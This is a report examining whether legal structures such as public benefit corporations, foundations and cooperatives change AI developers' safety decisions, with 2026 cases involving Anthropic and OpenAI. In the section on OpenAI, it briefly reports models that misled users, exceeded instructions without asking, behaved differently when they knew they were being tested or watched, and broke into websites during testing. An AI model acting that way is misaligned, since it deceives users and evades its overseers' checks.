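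Attorneys general can demand documents without filing a lawsuit. They can also intervene before a charity completes a transaction, while it still needs their cooperation and has reason to bargain. If bargaining fails, they can ask a court to block the transaction, recover assets or remove people who have misused them. The attorneys general of Delaware and California bargained in this way to obtain the 2025 terms on OpenAI's safety decisions and nonprofit control. Musk sued before those negotiations ended and got nothing from the court.

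These powers work only if an attorney general is willing to use them, and members of the public usually cannot force one to act. The two officials and OpenAI can also renegotiate their terms. Fried told Gioino that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask for changes if its structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. OpenAI has since postponed its listing, which makes this possibility more important, although either state could refuse.

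Anthropic has never been a charity, so attorneys general have no comparable authority over its assets. They can enforce consumer protection and other general laws against it, as against any company. The Associated Press reported in June 2026 that Florida had sued OpenAI for allegedly marketing ChatGPT despite serious risks to users' safety. California sued OpenAI over its testing practices that November. Delaware's attorney general can also ask a court to revoke a company's charter if the company abuses its powers, but closing a company is too drastic a response to most disagreements about what benefits humanity.

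### The CIC Regulator

A public official enforces a community interest company's (CIC's) purpose and its asset lock. An outsider who cannot sue a CIC can report it to the Office of the Regulator of Community Interest Companies, which investigates complaints and decides what action, if any, to take.

Under the 2004 Act that created CICs, the Regulator can:

- appoint or remove directors;
- appoint a manager to take over some or all of the company's affairs;
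- place the company's property in the hands of an official holder;
- sue in the company's name;
- ask a court to close the company.

The Regulator can use the strongest of these powers only on grounds such as mismanagement, a threat to the company's property or failure to serve the community. If the directors of an AI developer hid test results showing that a model was dangerous from a funder, the Regulator might treat that as mismanagement and replace them. The Regulator would have less reason to intervene if the directors openly released a risky model that a reasonable person might think useful.

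The Act requires the Regulator to use these powers only as far as necessary to maintain confidence in CICs. Delaware has no equivalent official for PBCs. Members of a CIC can also ask a court for permission to sue its directors on the company's behalf. They don't need a minimum holding, but they too have to show that the directors breached a duty to the company.

### Cooperative members and B Lab

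Members of a cooperative can enforce its purpose more easily, by voting. Under the EU regulation that governs READ-COOP, members with a tenth of the votes can demand a general meeting and set its agenda, so a few dozen people could do this at a cooperative with about 255 members. At the meeting, they can question managers and try to elect a different board. If they lose the vote, they may be able to challenge a breach of the law or the cooperative's statutes in a national court, but not a policy they merely think unwise.

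Outsiders have no such vote. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can cancel a society's registration if it isn't a genuine cooperative, but this protects the cooperative form rather than the people affected by the society's products.

B Lab can enforce its standards only by withdrawing certification. In July 2024 it decertified four agencies owned by the advertising group Havas, after campaigners and other B Corps complained about the group's work for the oil company Shell. Outsiders without shares therefore got a result they probably could not have won in court, but B Lab could not cancel the Shell contract. It has no power over OpenAI and Anthropic while they remain uncertified.

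### Auditing a purpose

All these enforcers need to know what a company has done. A listed company must have its financial statements audited, but no law requires an independent audit of whether a PBC has followed its mission, as CNA points out.

Under section 366(c) of the Delaware Code, a PBC's charter or bylaws can already require it to use an outside standard, obtain regular certification from a third party, or both. Such a requirement is safer in the charter, since directors can often change the bylaws by themselves. Legislators could make these checks compulsory, as France does for companies with a mission.

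The main objection is that neither an auditor nor a court can measure "benefit to humanity". For example, a model might help doctors diagnose rare diseases and also help criminals write malicious software. There is no accepted way to weigh those effects against each other, and a judge who tried would be substituting their own opinion for the directors'. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press in an article carried by Boston 25 News that people immersed in Silicon Valley might not even ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit. That is a good argument for outside scrutiny, but outsiders would still need something definite to check.

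An audit could be useful without measuring the benefit. Financial auditors check whether a company's accounts are fair, not whether its business is worthwhile. A safety auditor could similarly check whether a developer ran the tests it had promised, reported the results accurately and gave them to the board before a release. A company could still pass easily by promising very little, much as a B Corp can set its own targets for model safety, but investors and the public could at least see how little it had promised.

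Specific promises would also be easier to enforce in court. If a charter barred the release of a frontier model until a named outside evaluator had reported to the board, a judge would only have to check whether the report existed. Section 367 sets a minimum shareholding for claims about the balancing duty, so a stockholder with much less than $2m of shares could argue that the minimum did not apply to a breach of this separate rule. Someone endangered by the model would still need to find a stockholder willing to sue.

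## Whether legal form has changed what AI developers do

Few people can sue an AI developer for neglecting its purpose, so legal form has to work mainly by influencing decisions inside the company. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up time or revenue for safety in 2026. But nobody has shown that Anthropic's trust, OpenAI's foundation or either company's charter caused its best-known decisions that year, and conventional companies have sometimes exercised similar restraint.

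### What would count as evidence

The most convincing evidence would be a costly decision that a developer made because of its legal form and that a conventional company in the same position would not have made.

Any sensible company takes precautions that require little sacrifice, so such precautions don't show that its legal form affected its decisions. To trace a decision to legal form, we would need something like a board vote in which the directors appointed by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust prevailed, or minutes showing that OpenAI's directors relied on the safety clause in the company's certificate of incorporation.

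The hardest part of judging whether legal form has changed a developer's behaviour is comparing it with a conventional company, because conventional companies sometimes turn down business too. In June 2020, for example, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to American police until a federal law governed it. All three acted during protests over police violence, and these sales were a tiny part of their business.

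A structure could also influence decisions without any documented intervention. Anthropic's managers may never propose a risky release if they expect the trust's directors to oppose it. The lack of documented interventions is therefore only weak evidence that a structure has no effect, though it is not evidence that the structure works.

### Careful founders choose unusual forms

Founders choose their company's legal form, and those who worry about AI are more likely to choose an unusual one. Any care their companies take may therefore come from the founders rather than the form.

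Suppose, using invented figures, that careful people start 10 of 100 AI companies, and eight of those 10 adopt an unusual legal form. Nine of the other 90 also adopt one, perhaps for publicity. Careful founders delay a risky model 60% of the time and the others 10% of the time, whatever form they chose.

| Form | Careful founders | Other founders | Expected delays | Share that delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
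| Unusual | 8 | 9 | 5.7 | 34% |
| Conventional | 2 | 81 | 9.3 | 11% |

The companies with unusual forms would delay three times as often, even though the form had no effect.

A company that changed its legal form but kept its leaders would give better evidence of whether legal form matters. OpenAI came close to this in October 2025, when it kept Sam Altman as chief executive and became a public benefit corporation. But its models also became much more capable, and two attorneys general had begun to supervise its safety commitments, so any change in its behaviour could have several causes.

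### Lévesque's comparison of three developers

*Public Good or Private Gain?*, by the law professor Maroussia Lévesque (2026), compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Google DeepMind, which belongs to the conventional company Alphabet. In this guest report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, she describes each company's structure, assesses its conduct and then considers how outsiders could enforce its mission. OpenAI also allows a comparison over time, because it has been a nonprofit, a capped-profit company and a PBC.

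All three companies say they want to benefit humanity, but Lévesque concludes that they resolve conflicts between mission and money "in favor of financial interest". She argues that this is because AI takes so much capital that developers have to keep investors satisfied, whatever their legal form.

Google DeepMind is a good comparison because its founders also worried about AI and asked Google for a structure like a nonprofit's. Comparing it with Anthropic therefore helps separate the effect of the founders' concern from the effect of legal form. If form had a large effect, Google DeepMind, as the conventional company, should have behaved noticeably worse, but Lévesque found that all three put money first. However, Alphabet can pay for AI research out of its advertising profits, so Google DeepMind may face less pressure from investors than the other two, which could hide a benefit of their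 structures.

Financial pressure also varies over time. Lévesque notes that Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26bn in the first nine months of 2026, less than 4% of its $33.2bn revenue. Its commitments to buy computing power are a heavier burden.

AI companies have made some decisions that cost them money or time, so the claim that they always put financial interest first is too broad. Lévesque's *Coming Soon* (2026), an advance summary, makes the narrower and more defensible claim that corporate structure alone does not force AI companies to live up to their missions.

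Anthropic's lobbying in the autumn of 2026 is evidence for her view. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin describes a draft federal bill that the company had quietly circulated. To halt a model's training, the Commerce Secretary would have had to personally take a detailed case to a federal court in Washington, show an imminent risk and prove that nothing milder would work. Any order would have expired after 45 days. The bill would also have stopped states from requiring developers to publish their safety plans. The Next Web reported that Anthropic later called the bill's wording on state laws imprecise and promised to rewrite it. The company's public purpose did not prevent the first draft, and outsiders do not know whether the trustees saw it.

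Lévesque expects stock market listings to weaken developers' incentives to put mission above profit, but also to give campaigners new ways to apply pressure, because securities law requires listed companies to disclose more and activists can buy their shares. At Anthropic, activist shareholders would have to rely on publicity, access to records and lawsuits, because they cannot outvote the founders. Wiblin has more confidence in pressure from employees, journalists and advocates, because companies fear losing the staff they need. Such pressure also works on conventional companies.

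### Safety grades and company structure

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, publishes an index that grades AI companies on safety. In an indicator on company structure, the institute calls Anthropic's and OpenAI's structures uncommon and lists Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud simply as for-profit companies. It also notes that xAI, which dropped its benefit corporation status in 2024, still claimed that status in court a year later.

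Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies for the July 2026 edition. Anthropic ranked first with a C+, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*. Meta ranked fourth, Alibaba Cloud sixth, xAI seventh and the French developer Mistral last. The Chinese companies were all in the bottom half, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind must have ranked second and third, in some order.

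Both companies with unusual structures finished in the top three. If the rankings were random, two particular companies would both finish there one time in 12. The result is suggestive, but the third company has a conventional structure. The grades also partly measure structure, because governance and accountability is one of the index's six categories, so an unusual structure could raise a company's grade without making its models any safer. Grades also depend on how much a company reveals, and Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey.

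Rankings can change without any change in legal form. Since the previous edition, Meta had risen two places and xAI had fallen three, though both remained conventional companies. *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (WBUR, 2026) reports that the institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier safety commitments. Of these four, only Anthropic and OpenAI have unusual structures.

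Frontier AI has two companies with unusual legal forms, too few for a reliable statistical comparison with conventional developers. If conventional developers withheld a risky model 10% of the time and developers with unusual forms did so 30% of the time, a study would need about 60 companies of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Counting several decisions by each company would not solve the problem, because the same people make all of that company's decisions.

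### Three decisions in 2026

With so few companies, the details of individual decisions are more informative than averages. Three decisions in 2026 came with at least some cost.

| Decision | Who explained it in public | Known cost | Documented role for trust, foundation or charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps limits on military use, February | Dario Amodei, chief executive | A contract worth up to $200m and a Pentagon ban | None |
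| OpenAI cancels the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems | A planned product launch | None |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, announced in November | Dario Amodei | At least six weeks, and staff moved to safety work | None |

#### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon banned the company. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

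The contract's maximum value was only about 1.2% of the $16.3bn in revenue that the Los Angeles Times reports for Anthropic in the first half of 2026. The refusal nevertheless passes the test of cost, because the greater danger was that defence contractors would protect their own government business by dropping Claude. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company still listed the Pentagon among the risks to its investors in October.

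Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, who study corporate law, think that legal form helps to explain why Anthropic and OpenAI responded differently (*Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). They see Anthropic as a company that exists mainly to pursue a social mission, and OpenAI, since its restructuring, as one that earns money for a charity to spend. OpenAI can present a military contract as a source of income for medical research, they argue, and its foundation has promised $25bn for health and for protecting society against AI risks. Anthropic has no charitable parent to fund, so it has to justify such a contract by its own mission.

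Their theory is plausible, but the dispute doesn't test it well. Eldar and Ørberg do not identify any decision by Anthropic's trust, which had not yet elected a majority of the board in February. They point out that stockholders did not use their power to override the trust, but the stockholders may have agreed with the refusal or lacked the votes. They also say that OpenAI's foundation has few clear rules for balancing safety against income. But the safety clause in OpenAI's certificate, which rules out considering stockholders' interests, is one such rule, though it is unclear whether it covers a military contract.

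Anthropic also had business reasons to refuse. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined because they knew the company for some responsible practice, and that customers sometimes respond the same way. A conventional board could have approved the refusal on those grounds under the protection of the business judgment rule.

At least one conventional company has made a comparable choice. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. It also promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in 2025. The Future of Life Institute finds that several developers, including Anthropic, have gradually reversed earlier bans on military use. Anthropic refused two specific uses rather than all military work, and The Straits Times cites media reports that the US government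 used its technology in operations in Venezuela and Iran.

#### The pretraining delay

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a large model. On 30 November 2026, 11 days after Anthropic's listing, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. He said the company needed time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

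*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's announcement that begins "We recently decided" and mentions neither Anthropic's board nor its trust. A commenter asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining other models and would use its computers for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway.

Outsiders cannot check the original timetable. The best evidence that Anthropic did delay is that its registration statement had already disclosed a postponement of more than a month in October, and a false statement there could expose the company to lawsuits. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points this out and, though otherwise scathing about the announcement, accepts for this reason that Anthropic moved something.

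The delay has also taken some of the company's engineers away from improving models' abilities. Dozens have moved to safety and security, and more than 100 others are following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller-scale research continues, which will recover some of the lost time.

Investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. Index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. But it suggests that directors had little to fear from stockholders over a delay of this size.

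Anthropic's six-week delay may do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) explains that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone them by a median of only two to three days. That is about 5% to 7% of the six weeks, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. If it continued to do so as AI took over AI research, the group's model predicts that full automation of that research would be delayed by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

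These estimates measure only speed, but a company can also reduce risk without delaying its model, for example by stopping a hostile government from stealing it. However, preventing theft also protects stockholders' property, so a conventional company would have a strong business reason to do the same.

Anthropic has also not bound itself to repeat the decision. On the day of the listing, Amodei, its chief executive, promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident in its systems' safety and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times. The charter does not contain that promise. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presented the November measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He also wants legislation because he does not think the public should rely on companies to regulate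 themselves.

An earlier decision probably did Anthropic more commercial harm. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had likely given up a significant part of a several-month lead. Anthropic feared that people would use Mythos for cyberattacks, and gave it first to a few trusted organisations. The delay is good evidence that the company will sometimes accept a commercial loss, but there is again no published account of the trust taking part in the decision.

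Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, has followed these decisions closely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes does not, and sometimes has little choice.

#### OpenAI's cancelled release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had not met the company's standard for staying within the limits of a task and telling users what it had done, according to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). In testing, the model was more likely than its predecessor to mislead users and to exceed its instructions without asking. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) cites the *Wall Street Journal*'s view that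 major AI companies rarely call off a release for safety reasons.

The foundation's safety committee had the power to stop the release, but none of these accounts shows that the committee used it. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026) places the decision after weeks of reports that OpenAI's models had broken into websites during testing. A conventional company under the same scrutiny might well have halted the release too. Halting it also had an obvious business case, because customers have little use for an AI agent that hides its mistakes.

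OpenAI was less cautious with the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. Rodriguez (2026) recounts in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that the company paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. But the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers said they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. British government researchers later found that the model carried out cyberattacks in simulations more often than its predecessors did.

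OpenAI released one worrying model and withheld the next under the same legal structure, so the structure cannot explain the difference, although it may have made both decisions easier or harder. OpenAI's safety framework allows it to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. The safety clause does not prevent directors from deciding that restraint is pointless if competitors do not exercise it too.

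The best evidence that a legal structure has changed a developer's conduct is Zico Kolter's testimony that the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee twice formally asked for a delay. We don't know how long the delays were, what they cost, or whether managers would have agreed to them anyway. A conventional company could set up a similar committee, but its board could abolish it.

### Larger samples from outside AI

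Researchers have studied hundreds of benefit corporations, cooperatives and foundation-owned companies in other industries. These studies reduce the problem of small samples, but most of them measure profits, survival or compliance with paperwork requirements, not how much harm a company does to outsiders.

#### Benefit corporations

The clearest finding about benefit corporations is that many ignore their reporting duties. *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), by the law professor J. Haskell Murray, found that fewer than 10% of the early benefit corporations it examined had published the annual reports required by state law. Most were small private businesses with no legal department, and OpenAI and Anthropic are much less likely to miss a deadline that journalists and attorneys general are watching. But publishing a report costs little, and outsiders can easily check whether a company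 has done it. If companies neglect even that duty when nobody enforces it, the vaguer duty to balance profit against the public interest is unlikely to change their behaviour much by itself.

Investors do not seem to avoid public benefit corporations (PBCs) altogether. In *The Future or Fancy?* (2021), Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon found that nearly 300 Delaware PBCs had raised more than $2.5bn in early investment between 2013 and 2019. That averages less than $10m each, enough for an ordinary startup but very little for a frontier AI developer. Anthropic's listing is stronger evidence that a PBC can raise money on the scale AI requires, though few companies could match its growth.

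#### Worker cooperatives

Worker cooperatives compare well with conventional companies on productivity. In *Productivity, Capital, and Labor in Labor-Managed and Conventional Firms* (2012), Fathi Fakhfakh, Virginie Pérotin and Mónica Gago followed French companies of both kinds over several years and found that the cooperatives produced at least as much from the same labour and capital. In several industries, the conventional companies would have produced more if they had organised their work as the cooperatives did.

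Cooperatives may last longer than conventional companies. In *Are Worker-Managed Firms More Likely to Fail Than Conventional Enterprises?* (2014), Gabriel Burdín used administrative records on Uruguayan companies from 1997 to 2009. After he excluded the smallest businesses and allowed for tax differences, worker-managed companies closed at a rate 24% to 38% lower than conventional ones.

These results are evidence against the common claim that democratic businesses are inefficient, but they come from companies that workers could afford to own. Training a frontier model takes more capital than the staff of almost any company could provide. People also tend to start cooperatives in industries where the form suits the work, so a company chosen at random might not do as well if it became a cooperative.

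Pay would be another obstacle for an AI cooperative. *Wages, Employment, and Capital in Capitalist and Worker-Owned Firms* (Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi, 2006) compared Italian companies from 1982 to 1994 and found that wages were about 14% lower and more volatile in cooperatives, while employment was steadier. In a recession, members may prefer a pay cut to losing colleagues. An AI researcher with offers from several companies has little need for that job security and would notice the lower pay.

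#### Companies owned by foundations

Eldar and Ørberg compare OpenAI's present structure to those of Novo Nordisk, IKEA and Carlsberg, which charitable or other foundations control. Denmark has enough foundation-owned companies to study statistically. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that these companies borrowed less, kept their managers longer and survived longer than other Danish companies. According to a widely quoted figure from this research, about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, against about 10% of others. At a constant risk of failure, about 1.3% of foundation-owned companies would fail each year, compared with 5.6% of others.

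Part of this gap probably arises because founders often transfer a business to a foundation late in life, when it is already successful, while companies that fail early are never transferred. Still, the findings on debt and managers' tenure suggest that a foundation can protect a company from short-term pressure.

That protection may not transfer to AI. A Danish manufacturer could grow slowly from its own profits and borrow little. OpenAI depends on repeated sales of shares and has committed to buying enormous amounts of computing power, so it has to satisfy people outside the foundation. Survival is also a poor measure of how responsibly an AI developer behaves. OpenAI has promised to stop competing with a careful rival if that rival comes close to building AGI, and a foundation that cared most about OpenAI's survival would have reason to break that promise.

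In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Henry Hansmann and Thomsen measured how separate the boards of Danish foundations were from the boards of the companies they control, including how many directors sat on both. Companies performed better financially when the two boards were more separate. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that distance helps a foundation judge managers objectively instead of becoming involved in their decisions. The link may instead exist because better-run foundations prefer separate boards, and financial performance is not the same as safety. But a safety overseer also needs to judge managers objectively, and nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors sit on the board of the company they oversee.
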